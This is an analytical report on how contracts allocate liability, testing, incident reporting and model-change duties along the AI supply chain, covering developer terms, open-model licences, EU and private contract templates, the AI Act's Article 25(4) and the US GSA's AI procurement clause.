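| Cap on each side's liability | What the customer paid in the 12 months before the event | What the customer paid in the previous 12 months |
| Exceptions to the cap | Indemnities, unpaid fees, gross negligence and wilful misconduct | Indemnities |
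| Supplier covers | Claims that its services infringe intellectual property | The same, including claims about outputs |
| Customer covers | Claims about its own application, its content or its breach of the agreement | Claims about its inputs, or about use that breaks the usage policy and certain other limits |

Suppose the triage company buys directly from a developer on terms like these and pays $60,000 a year. The tool underrates the severity of a patient's symptoms, and the patient wins $2 million from the triage company. The company can recover at most $60,000 from the developer. To recover anything, it has to show that the developer was negligent or broke one of its few promises.

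The patient might sue the developer for negligence instead. Under OpenAI's agreement, the triage company would then have to defend OpenAI and pay any damages, with no cap, because the claim concerns the customer's application. An arbitrator might refuse to make the company pay for OpenAI's own negligence, since many American states require clearer wording for that. Anthropic's version of this duty is narrower, though it might cover a claim that the model misread a nurse's notes if that counts as a claim about inputs. So the written cap is the same for both sides, but it protects the developer much better than the customer when an output injures somebody.

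The suppliers are more generous about copyright. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, extend its indemnity to claims that an output infringes someone's rights, unless the customer disabled or ignored the relevant filters or safety features. Under the main agreement, OpenAI cannot materially reduce this protection without the customer's written consent. In April, Google Cloud (2026) listed the services its indemnity covers, and it has explained that the cover assumes customers follow responsible AI practices. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, excludes claims that arise because the customer's inputs infringed someone's rights, according to wording that ConductAtlas reproduces.

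These copyright promises show that suppliers can accept open-ended liability in a standard contract and use it to reward customers for being careful, but the promises do not cover physical injury. Customers get even less protection for beta services. OpenAI gives no indemnity for these services, and Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit its liability for them to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is lower.

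### The case for liability limits

A developer sells the same model to a company that writes birthday cards and to one that ranks emergency patients. The second company decides how to word its instructions, which outputs the nurses see and whether anyone checks them, and the developer doesn't know those choices. The American Institute of Architects gave a similar reason for leaving site safety with the contractor.

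Another reason for the cap is the size of the possible losses. If 2,000 customers each pay $60,000 a year, the developer earns $120 million from them. If a faulty update leaves each of them with a $2 million claim, the claims total $4 billion, but under the cap the developer owes at most $120 million. Such losses are also hard to insure. An insurer can cover thousands of factories against fire because few of them burn in the same year, but thousands of businesses can run on the same model and be hit by the same fault in the same week. Without a cap, the developer would have to charge everyone more or refuse customers in risky fields. Anthropic's terms describe the limits as "an essential basis of the bargain".

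These are good reasons for limiting liability when a customer uses a model for an unsuitable purpose, but they are weaker when the fault lies in the model. Only the developer can test a new version before release. Only the developer chose the training data, too, and suppliers already accept uncapped liability for copyright claims about that data. Developers could also know more about their customers. Cobbe and colleagues found few if any checks on what small customers intended to do with an AI service.

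The reasons for a liability cap also don't explain why a supplier should have no duty to tell customers about a fault it has found. A warning costs far less than a $4 billion claim, but it can become evidence in a lawsuit, so the supplier's lawyers have a reason to resist promising to give warnings.

### When the supplier changes the terms or the model

Anthropic can change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice, or immediately if the law has changed. It offers to email customers about changes, which do not apply to past events. A customer who dislikes the new terms can leave but cannot keep the old ones. Both sides must sign any other amendment.

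These notice clauses cover terms and prices but not the models' behaviour. However, OpenAI must notify a customer if an update "materially reduces the Services functionality". The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the agreement on thirty days' notice. This duty would probably not apply to the update that made the triage tool underrate chest pain in older women. The model would have kept all its functions and might have improved on average, so OpenAI could reasonably conclude that it did not have to notify anyone.

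Suspension is also a safety risk if a hospital depends on the tool. Anthropic may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes is breaking the usage policy. It may also suspend service if one of its vendors cuts it off, if the law forbids it to serve the customer, or if serving the customer would materially raise its costs. It promises reasonable efforts to give written notice but accepts no liability for the consequences. OpenAI also promises reasonable efforts to warn customers, but can suspend them without warning where reasonably necessary.

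Customers may struggle to find out how far these powers extend, because both agreements send disputes to binding arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so published rulings are unlikely to build up as they did for the ISDA form. Anthropic's terms also treat neither side as the drafter, which removes the rule that an ambiguous standard term counts against whoever wrote it, a common protection for the weaker party.

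### Rules for the user

The suppliers' most detailed safety rules are in their usage policies. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas dates 12 November 2026, applies to business customers, people who use its models through a cloud host, and the end users of products built on those models. It bans uses such as weapons development and sets conditions for eleven high-risk areas, including access to healthcare, which includes setting triage priority.

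Under these conditions, a qualified person with the authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it. The affected person must also be told that AI was involved. In the hospital, a nurse would have to check the suggested urgency before it determined a patient's place in the queue, and the hospital would have to tell the patient about the tool. Where a model controls machinery that could hurt someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time. Limits on things like speed, force or dose must not depend on the model's output.

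OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also ban automating high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including medicine, without human review. A rule that rivals impose on nearly all their customers comes close to de facto governance. These two companies don't make up the whole market, but a small firm that builds on either company's models has to plan for human review, whether or not any law requires it.

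One supplier can also change such a rule quickly. Anthropic's 2025 policy applied the high-risk conditions only to consumer-facing uses and excluded dealings between businesses, so a triage score that only hospital staff see was probably exempt. The 2026 version covers anyone who uses the model for a listed purpose. The governments that issued bonds with the pari passu clause took almost three years to start changing it, while Anthropic extended its rule to all its customers with one new edition and could relax it just as easily.

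A usage policy reaches the end user mainly through the customer. OpenAI's customers must not permit their users to break its policies, and AWS (2025) bars customers from allowing others to use its AI services, including the third-party models it hosts, for prohibited purposes. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns that a seller's own terms may also apply, so the triage company could have to follow two sets of restrictions for one model. The nurse has probably never seen either set, so in practice the triage company is responsible for what the nurse does.

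Between July and December 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts for breaking its rules, according to Anthropic (2026). The total covers every kind of violation, including breaches of the rules on which countries may use the service, so it doesn't show how often Anthropic checks that a nurse reviews the scores. This would be difficult to check, because the text sent to the model looks much the same whether or not a nurse reads the answer.

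### Agents and the limits of surveys

Suppliers have extended users' responsibility to agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Under OpenAI's service terms, users are responsible for what its agentic features do on their behalf and must provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences. Anthropic requires users to make sure that the agents they build or deploy follow its policy. In October 2026 Google Cloud extended its restrictions on customers to cover "AI Agents", according to ConductAtlas.

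*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, published in May 2026, found the same approach in the terms of nine coding tools. Two researchers independently read the terms, using links last checked on 12 February, and sorted the clauses by subject. The providers consistently gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. They differed more over who pays for losses. Replit and Cursor, for example, require users to cover some of the provider's losses, while Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at $100 or the amount paid, whichever is greater.

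The paper argues that these terms treat an agent's actions as the user's own, however much the agent did without supervision. That made sense when a programmer accepted or rejected each suggested line, but it makes less sense when an agent changes hundreds of files overnight, because the user may be unable to review them all and the provider decided how the agent was trained. Users still choose what access to give an agent, so they should keep some of the responsibility.

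The study's sample is small, and its only Amazon document is a service level agreement from 2023. The study also left out OpenAI's and Anthropic's business agreements, though these follow the same pattern. A larger survey of public terms would still miss what the biggest customers negotiate in private. Anthropic has reworded its commercial terms for US government buyers, and the reseller Carahsoft publishes that version. Anthropic's usage policy also lets it tailor restrictions for some government customers, and OpenAI grants approved partners case-by-case exceptions. Surveys of published terms therefore show what most small customers sign, but show little of what a hospital group or a bank could get if it asked.

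### Restrictions on open models

A company that runs its own model can close a customer's account, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot, because anyone can download the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and run the model on their own computers. Any restriction on use therefore has to come with the licence.

Responsible AI Licences, or RAILs, were designed for this purpose. BigScience, the research collaboration behind the BLOOM language model, published well-known versions in 2022. These list forbidden uses and require anyone who passes on the model or a modified version to include the same restrictions in their own licence as an enforceable term. This flow-down clause runs towards the user, the opposite direction from the one the hospital wanted. Meta's licence for its Llama models also incorporates a usage policy.

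In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how common such restrictions are among the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, as of 11 January 2026.

| What came with the model | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|
| A model card, the developer's description of the model | 99.6% |
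| Safety-specific fields in that documentation | 75.2% |
| A permissive open-source licence | 61.4% |
| A usage policy | 21.2% |

Most of the models with a usage policy, 17.8 per cent of the total, had a custom licence with the restrictions built in. These licences include RAILs, Meta's licence and the one for some DeepSeek models. The other 3.4 per cent were Google's Gemma models, which have a separate policy.

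The researchers did not count Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up another 19.2 per cent, as having a usage policy. Alibaba has published one for them, but neither the model cards nor the licences refer to it. Including Qwen would almost double the share of models with a policy, but the policy probably does not bind many Qwen users, because most of the models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which already grants broad, unconditional rights to use them.

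Download counts are a rough measure of use, since one downloaded copy can serve millions of people. The study recorded whether safety information was present, and much of what it found was general, such as a warning that a model "may generate harmful content". How much a developer documented depended mainly on which company it was and hardly at all on how popular the model was, so user demand does not seem to be pushing developers towards a common standard.

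Use restrictions can also disappear when one model is used to train another. DeepSeek restricts how its own large models may be used, but its distilled models (smaller ones trained to imitate a larger model) come under the permissive MIT licence and the terms of whichever model they were built on.

Chae and colleagues doubt that developers could enforce most of these policies. American courts are sceptical of terms that a user could reach only through a link and never clearly accepted. It is also unclear whether copyright, the usual basis for an open licence, protects model weights. And developers usually cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. Including the policy in the licence deals with the first problem but does little about the other two.

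They propose a standard usage policy and a revised Apache licence with the policy attached, and suggest that sites like Hugging Face remove or restrict models repeatedly linked to misuse. Such sites may be more promising enforcers because they can act without suing, although they cannot recall copies already downloaded.

### Who has to test and report

For hosted models, most duties to share information fall on the customer. OpenAI's customers must promptly report unauthorised access, and Anthropic's must report a compromised account and answer reasonable questions about how they use the service. For models it designates "Covered Models", Anthropic may also keep and review what customers send and receive. This right overrides any earlier promise not to retain the data and applies even when the customer uses the model through a cloud host.

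Customers get less information back. Once a year, a customer can ask OpenAI for its latest independent audit report. The audit covers security controls, so it doesn't assess how well the model reads a nurse's notes. The report is also confidential. The triage company may share it with its own staff, affiliates, contractors and agents, which do not include the hospital.

Customers have little contractual right to test the model's safety, and OpenAI's usage policies ban "unsolicited safety testing". Anthropic asks people to report harmful outputs, but the warranty and update clauses in the two agreements don't require the supplier to pass such reports on to other customers. If ten hospitals reported that the same model had missed heart attacks in older women, each would know about its own cases and only the developer would see the pattern. Some laws might require the developer to act, but those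 clauses would not require it to warn other hospitals.

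## What do the published AI contract templates require?

Suppliers' terms give customers little right to test a model or be told about its faults. Public bodies and lawyers' associations have published templates that give customers more rights, and the best known are probably the EU's model clauses for public authorities that buy AI. According to Living-in.EU's *Standard EU model contractual AI clauses*, legal experts drafted the clauses. Living-in.EU, a European network for digital cities, then reviewed them with a European Commission department and a group of large public buyers.

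An early text of the EU's AI model contractual clauses circulated in April 2023, and a Commission-supported community of practice for public buyers published the clauses that September. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* dates the current version to 5 March 2025, after the EU had adopted its AI Act. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for high-risk AI, a light version for other AI, and a commentary. The Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or rank emergency patients.

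The full version of the clauses, the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), carries a disclaimer that it is a working document and does not reflect the Commission's official position. Buyers use it at their own risk. They attach it to a main agreement that covers matters such as price and general liability.

### What the full EU version asks of a supplier

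Before delivery, the supplier must identify the risks that the system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds it set in advance, and repeat the tests in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks. A hospital could therefore have the triage company test its tool on the hospital's systems before any nurse relied on it. The supplier must also document the risks, tests and safeguards and keep those documents current until the contract ends, but it decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

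The system must automatically record events that could reveal a danger or a significant change. The supplier keeps these logs and hands them over when the contract ends, and an optional clause gives the buyer access in real time. The supplier has to keep only the logs it controls, which may exclude much of what happens inside a model it rents from someone else.

The human oversight clause requires the supplier to design the system so that the people in charge can understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The supplier must therefore make human review practical, whereas Anthropic's usage policy requires the customer to arrange it.

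The audit article is the strongest. The buyer may audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, and may send an independent auditor. The supplier must provide information, make staff available for interviews and open its premises. If the audit finds a breach, the supplier must correct the breach within a reasonable period set by the buyer or be in default. The buyer may publish the conclusions. The buyer pays for the auditor and a reasonable fee for the supplier's time, but doesn't owe that fee if the supplier has failed to meet its obligations.

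Between audits, a supplier that has reason to think the system breaches the clauses must correct the system immediately and inform the buyer, though the article sets no deadline for informing the buyer. The supplier must have procedures for reporting serious incidents, but no clause expressly requires it to report them to the buyer.

These articles only partly protect the hospital against the update that made the triage tool underrate chest pain in older women. The supplier must formally reassess the system only if the supplier itself substantially modifies it, and here the model's developer made the change. The clauses also contain no flow-down duty. Although the technical documents must describe the supplier's contracts for third-party models, the supplier need not obtain any particular promise in them.

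The hospital's best argument is that the supplier must keep the system compliant for the whole contract, so a drop in accuracy could be a breach whoever caused it. Whether it is a breach depends on the accuracy the contract requires, which the clauses leave to an annex whose entire printed text is "Describe here the required levels of accuracy."

*EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, Wall's practitioner's guide for the IAPP, reports that both the full and light versions of the clauses cover risk management, logging, human oversight and immediate corrective action. Only the full version requires a quality management system, a formal conformity assessment and detailed audit terms. A hospital that bought a low-risk scheduling tool on the light version would therefore have to write its own audit clause or copy the one in the full version.

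### An empty shell, or a new reference text?

Sanchez-Graells (2025), a legal scholar who specialises in public procurement, argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the clauses leave the difficult decisions to the buyer. Sanchez-Graells had called the 2023 version an empty regulatory shell and found that the update changed almost nothing of substance. The annex on accuracy is still blank, the annex on robustness and cybersecurity is nearly blank, and the new commentary adds little about how to fill them in.

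The criticism has three parts. First, the clauses leave their substantive requirements to technical standards, which are written by bodies outside the contract and may protect the public poorly. Second, where no suitable standard exists, the parties must negotiate the requirements themselves. A public buyer with little expertise will probably accept what the supplier proposes, and may then believe that signing the template has dealt with the risk. Third, the few buyers who could complete the annexes well would probably have written similar clauses anyway.

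Sanchez-Graells goes a little too far in saying that the clauses contain no substantive constraints, since the right to inspect a supplier's premises and publish the results is one. But an auditor needs something to measure the system against. The 2023 article on logs referred to recognised standards where they existed. The 2025 text dropped that reference and requires only traceability "appropriate to the Intended Purpose", which gives an auditor even less to measure against.

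Standard forms normally contain blanks, and most of the bargaining over an ISDA agreement happens in its schedule. But dealers usually know what they want to write there, and some forms supply an answer when the parties do not. If the parties to an AIA building contract name nobody to decide their disputes, the architect decides them. But a hospital that leaves the accuracy annex blank gets only a promise of an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Sanchez-Graells suggests a library of worked-out options for each annex, which would help small buyers most. Sanchez-Graells's larger proposal is an independent authority that would approve public purchases of AI and certify the standards behind them.

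Practitioners are more enthusiastic. Wall writes that the clauses are "rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice standards" for private contracts. Punzi and colleagues call them an emerging reference framework that could reduce the imbalance between model developers and the firms that build on their models. The claim about reducing the imbalance seems optimistic, because the clauses bind the firm that sells to a public buyer but place no duties on the developer whose model that firm uses.

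Neither gives a figure for how many contracts use the clauses. Wall also thinks even the light version is often excessive, and that a vendor may meet many of the requirements with its existing security terms and a quality certificate. Companies may well be borrowing individual clauses, but that falls far short of de facto governance, where nearly everyone signs the same rule.

### Templates for private buyers

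*Artificial Intelligence Contractual Clauses* (2023), published by the Society for Computers and Law, a British association for technology lawyers, shows how much suppliers' and customers' terms for an AI contract can differ. It prints a supplier's version and a customer's version side by side. The supplier's version is for a ready-made product and the customer's is for a custom-built one, though the society says these pairings are artificial.

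The supplier's version lets the supplier audit the customer and update the system without notice, and the customer must report any problems or unexpected results. In the customer's version, the supplier must test for unlawful discrimination before installation, and its updates must not make the system perform worse. An optional clause lets the customer have the system rolled back to an earlier version. If the supplier fails to keep the required records, the customer may benefit from a presumption on any point the missing records would have proved.

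A note from the society also suggests that parties consider whether the supplier should report bias, defects or safety issues that other users have found. Such reports would help when ten hospitals each see a few missed heart attacks and only the supplier can see the pattern. Neither version contains a clause requiring them, so even a hospital that uses the customer's version has to write its own if it wants one.

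A year later, the Society for Computers and Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) turned the Act's requirements into sample wording for two companies contracting under English law. Its incident clause covers death, serious harm to health or property, and some other events. Either side must notify the other "as soon as possible" after establishing that the system caused, or is reasonably likely to have caused, such an incident. Optional wording extends the definition to suspected incidents.

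The duty to report changes is narrower. The supplier must tell the customer only if the system's legal classification changes, and neither side may change that classification without the other's written agreement. The chest pain update would not change the triage tool's classification, so the supplier would not have to report it. The drafters' notes suggest that parties consider adding a duty to report other changes.

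*Pro-Buyer AI Addendum*, which Lutz, Rubin and colleagues wrote with an American Bar Association task force on AI, is a supplement that American companies can add to an existing master agreement. It concentrates on who pays for losses. The vendor promises that its system will cause no harm, including economic loss, and accepts liability for losses from normal use even when the algorithm behaves unpredictably.

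| Template | Audience | Testing or audit right | Incident notice | Notice of model change | Flow-down | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, full version | Public buyers of high-risk AI | Supplier tests before delivery; buyer may audit yearly | Supplier reports breaches of the clauses; no deadline | New documents after a substantial modification | None | Indemnities for intellectual property and data rights; the rest in the main contract |
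| Society for Computers and Law, 2023, supplier's version | Businesses buying ready-made AI | Supplier may audit the customer | Customer reports problems | None in advance; a revised manual follows | None among the primary obligations | No promise that the system suits its purpose |
| Society for Computers and Law, 2023, customer's version | Businesses buying custom-built AI | Supplier tests for discrimination; audits on agreed terms | None | Optional log of differences between versions | None among the primary obligations | Optional presumption against a supplier that lacks records |
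| Society for Computers and Law, 2024 | Companies under the EU AI Act | Supplier promises that it has tested the system | Either side, as soon as possible | Only if the legal classification changes | Written agreements with component suppliers | Indemnities for intellectual property; the rest in the main contract |
| Lutz and colleagues | American business buyers | Vendor tests for bias and other harm | None | None | None | Vendor liable for losses from normal use |

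None of the five templates sets a deadline in hours or days for reporting an incident. Among them, the EU text has the best audit right, the society's 2024 clauses have the best incident notice, and the American addendum has the broadest liability. A hospital that wanted all three would have to combine clauses from different templates and would lose some of the benefit of familiar wording.

The addendum also protects buyers less than it appears to. If the triage company signed the addendum, it would owe the hospital the full loss from a patient's injury but could recover at most a year's fees from the developer. The addendum requires the vendor to carry at least $5 million of cyber-liability insurance per occurrence, but such policies mainly cover data breaches and may not pay when the system misjudges a patient. It also defines the "AI System" as the vendor's own proprietary technology.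 According to a drafting note, the definition could include third-party systems, but a buyer who overlooked the note might find that the promises did not clearly cover the developer's model. No careful vendor can promise that an AI system will never cause harm, so the addendum is probably more useful as an opening offer than as a finished contract.

The society's 2024 introduction acknowledges the same difficulty. A firm that sells somebody else's system will probably refuse to promise more than the provider has promised the firm. The triage company's promises to the hospital would therefore be limited by the terms it gets from the host and the developer.

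### The written agreements that Article 25(4) requires

Article 25(4) of the AI Act covers that upstream contract. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the "provider" of a high-risk system, which in the triage example is the triage company, must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a component or service for it. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

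This could help integrators a good deal. Developers of general-purpose models already have to give them some documentation, but Punzi and colleagues note that this is high-level and only a subset of what regulators can see. An Article 25(4) agreement could cover the rest. The society's 2024 clauses cover part of it with a sample promise that the model developer will supply the documentation the Act requires within five days of a written request and keep it up to date. The integrator still has to know what to ask for, and a developer selling on fixed terms has little reason to accept the clause.

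The Act allows the AI Office, the European Commission body that helps enforce it, to publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. *Recital 90*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says only that the Commission "could develop and recommend" such terms. In June 2026 Schnurr was still recommending what they might contain, and Punzi and colleagues, also writing in 2026, noted that none had yet appeared. The Commission has done similar work elsewhere, in its *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use*, which also covers standard clauses for cloud computing.

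The delay has no immediate legal effect, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as late 2027 or 2028 and reports that the AI Office is preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain.

Those guidelines will have to specify who must sign. The triage company buys the model through a cloud host and may have no negotiated contract with the developer. If Article 25(4) required a separate agreement with every upstream supplier, the company would have to find firms it has never dealt with and persuade them to sign. AI agents make this harder, because an agent may call an outside web service while running, and the service's operator may not know that a high-risk system is using it.

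Schnurr proposes following the contracts that already exist. The triage company would make its agreement with the host, and the host would get what it needed from the developer. Only suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system would have duties under Article 25(4). Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they had such a contract and had knowingly accepted the use.

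This is practical, but it weakens the duty where the hospital most needs it. The developer would owe the triage company nothing under Article 25(4), and Schnurr concedes that the article largely leaves open what the host can demand from the developer. The exclusion could also become boilerplate. If every large supplier added a sentence ruling out high-risk uses, a small integrator would have to negotiate permission for its use before it could negotiate for information. Schnurr's exception would prevent some suppliers from relying on such a sentence. A developer whose usage policy sets conditions for medical triage, as Anthropic's does, would struggle to argue to a direct customer that it had never accepted that use.

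Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a project that Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com supported. The paper says the companies bear no responsibility for its contents. Its emphasis on limiting suppliers' duties suits large suppliers, but finding unknown firms is a real problem, and several of its proposals would help integrators.

Schnurr proposes that suppliers send some information without being asked, particularly about updates, since a customer cannot ask about a change it has not heard of. Suppliers might also report serious incidents involving other customers' systems built on the same component, a clause that the society's 2023 templates left out. A trusted third party could check information too sensitive to give to the integrator, such as details of security weaknesses, and confirm that the supplier had dealt with them. In return, suppliers could refuse requests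 for information that the integrator did not need for a specific duty under the Act.

Schnurr accepts that contracts alone will not be enough, because the parties differ in power and knowledge and cooperation may fail after a serious incident. Integrators are already asking their suppliers how they will support the high-risk duties, so many integrators will probably sign agreements using their suppliers' wording before any official model terms exist.

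## What happened when the US government wrote its own AI clause?

The European Commission's model clauses are optional for public buyers, but the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing contracts for federal agencies, made its own clause mandatory. Since 19 October 2026, its contracting officers have had to include the clause in new contracts for large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. It is number 552.239-7001 in the GSA's acquisition regulation.

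### From draft to rule

Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, dates the clause's first draft to January 2026. A second followed on 6 March, and GSA planned to add it to the Multiple Award Schedule, its main set of standing contracts for commercial products and services. The Schedule works much like a master agreement, in that a firm settles the general terms once with GSA and agencies then place orders. GSA updates those terms in periodic "refreshes" and attached the AI clause to one of them. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) called the clause surprising and noted that this route bypassed formal rulemaking and left firms very little time to comment. GSA (2026) set a comment deadline of 3 April and said it would not formally respond.

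Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) describes immediate and significant criticism of the draft's broad scope and its ban on foreign AI. GSA then slowed down, publishing a new draft in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 17 June and scheduling listening sessions. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (GSA, 2026), invited comments until 3 August. Robles's *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms* (2026) reports that contractors preferred the new draft but still wanted changes. More than 75 comments arrived over the summer.

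GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a class deviation, a faster route than a formal rule. Koses (2026), the agency's senior procurement executive, explained the process in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. Contracting officers follow the new text instead of the published regulation until GSA withdraws it or makes a formal rule after another round of public comment. They could use the AI clause immediately and had to use it from 19 October. They can also add it to an existing contract, but the supplier must get something of value in return.

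The deviation gave GSA a working clause less than four months after the June draft. But firms had no formal chance to comment on the final wording before it took effect, and GSA can withdraw the clause as easily as it issued it. A supplier deciding whether to build new testing tools for the government has to consider that GSA might withdraw the clause.

### When the clause applies and what it overrides

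The clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which an LLM is a material feature, and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. It does not normally apply to a consultant who uses a chatbot internally to draft a report. The June draft also exempted LLMs embedded in common commercial products, such as word processors. In August, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to the government, asked GSA to widen this exemption to all commercial software with built-in AI (*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026). GSA instead wrote the final clause to expressly cover document and productivity tools that use an LLM.

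The clause prevails over a contractor's policies, terms of service or other commercial agreements where they conflict. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that the overridden terms include those a user accepts by clicking a button or browsing a site.

Suppose a federal veterans' hospital buys the triage tool through a GSA contract. The clause overrides the standard terms of the triage company, which is the contractor. But the company still buys its model from a cloud host on terms it cannot change. If the developer's usage policy forbids unsolicited safety testing and the government wants to test the tool, the company has made incompatible promises to the government and the developer. The clause decides which promise prevails between the company and the government, but it does not release the company from its promise to the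 developer. The Coalition raised this problem in August and asked for protection for contractors whose suppliers refuse to cooperate.

### Notices, tests and suspension

A law firm's summary and press reports describe the clause's main duties. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a technology writer's guide for private buyers, adds detail on model changes.

| Event | What the contractor owes | Time |
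|---|---|---|
| A material violation of the clause | Notice to the contracting officer | 72 hours |
| A change that materially increases bias, weakens guardrails or makes the model less accurate or truthful | Notice of the change, its purpose, how the supplier evaluated it and any harm found | 7 days after the contractor identifies it |
| The contractor plans to replace or withdraw a model | Reasonable efforts to give access to the old and new models together | At least 30 days for a major version, 15 for a minor one |
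| An outside provider announces that it will withdraw a model | Notice, and best efforts to give access to the successor as soon as it is available | Notice within 5 business days of hearing from the provider |

The second row would probably cover the update that made the triage tool underrate chest pain in older women. The clause counts an increase in bias separately from a loss of performance, so it could apply even if the new version was better on average. But the seven days run from the day the contractor identifies the change, which may be weeks after nurses started relying on the new version. The seven-day rule also applies only to changes, so it would not apply if the model had underrated chest pain since the day the hospital bought it.

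GSA has narrowed the 72-hour reporting duty to material violations. In June, a contractor had to report "any known non-adherence", and the Coalition complained that this would produce a stream of notices about trivial paperwork errors. That is plausible given Crossrail's experience with early warnings. But the contractor now decides first what is material, and it has a reason to decide that its own mistakes are not.

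Every draft kept the right to test a successor model, with the same 30-day and 15-day periods as in March. The clause requires only reasonable efforts, so the government has no guarantee of access. For models from large developers, the periods look easy to meet. In Zava's example, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a Claude model on 30 November, 61 days later, and recommended a successor. The triage company could compare the two models during those weeks, and so could the hospital if the company gave it access.

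The government can also run its own automated tests at any time on the system as deployed for its users, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the tools to do so. Testing the deployed system matters because a model can perform well by itself and badly inside a product. A test of the triage tool as nurses use it would cover the triage company's instructions and filters as well as the developer's model.

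The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), treated the government's test questions and methods as government data that the government need not disclose. Secret tests are harder to train for, but a supplier that fails one may not know what to fix. The March draft also let the government suspend use of the model at any time, while the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with the performance problems. The hospital would welcome the broader power, since it could stop using the tool on suspicion alone. A supplier might reasonably fear that an agency would use the power for reasons unrelated to safety.

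If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failings, the contractor must pay the cost of removing the system, up to 25 per cent of the order's value. The June draft left the percentage blank for each contracting officer to fill in, and the Coalition had asked for a standard ceiling because bidders could not price an unknown one.

For agents, the contractor must also provide a summary of the steps the system recorded, such as the sources it retrieved and which model handled a request. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", which should discourage officials from treating it as proof of why an agent acted. The requirement covers only the steps that the system performs and records, so a supplier that records few steps doesn't have to provide much.

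### Three points that moved

*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) compares the final clause with the June draft. Together with the text of the March draft and the Coalition's quotations from the June draft, this comparison shows how the clause changed across all three versions.

| Point | March | June | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to ensure a neutral, nonpartisan model; diversity, equity and inclusion given as an example of dogma | The model "must be truthful" and neutral; no example of dogma | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty |
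| Flow-down | Contractor answers for anyone who provides, operates or licenses the AI system | Duties attach to roles, such as developer or system operator | Duties pass to subcontractors that handle government data |
| Foreign and open models | Only American AI; no foreign components | Screening of foreign ownership according to risk | Foreign-control rules need not pass down to fully open models or open-source components |

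The June draft was stricter on neutrality than the one it replaced, because it required success rather than effort. The Coalition argued that no available model could meet an absolute standard of truthfulness, and that nobody could test for "ideological dogmas" objectively. It added that a firm building on another company's model might become liable for what that company had trained into the model. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms that objected to the June draft, and lists the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI among the industry's main complaints.

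GSA dropped nearly all of that language but kept the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend the model whatever the result. An agency that dislikes a model's politics can therefore still stop using it, though the supplier is less likely to have broken its contract. This seems better than the June arrangement, since courts would have struggled to decide whether a chatbot was nonpartisan.

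Bruce Andrews of Nvidia gave the principle behind the change to flow-down when he wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." This is plainly right for leaks, because a firm that never receives the government's data cannot leak it. It works less well for faults in the model. In the triage example, the clause covers the cloud host because it processes the nurses' notes. But if the model runs entirely on the host's servers, its developer may never see the notes. The developer would then fall outside the final definition of a subcontractor, even though its engineers noticed the problem with chest pain. The June draft would have covered it as the model's developer.

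The Coalition doubted that the June version would have worked either. It argued that large developers sell on fixed terms, do not accept flow-down clauses and do not sign a separate assurance for each contract. The Coalition speaks for firms that wanted lighter duties, but its description matches what Cobbe and colleagues found, even if Anthropic has made an exception for federal buyers. Its most useful suggestion was that GSA itself negotiate with the big developers and publish a list of those that had accepted its terms. GSA has bargaining power that a small triage company lacks, and a single negotiation could replace hundreds of hopeless ones. Under the final clause, the contractor must still use its best efforts to vet subcontractors and must document what it did.

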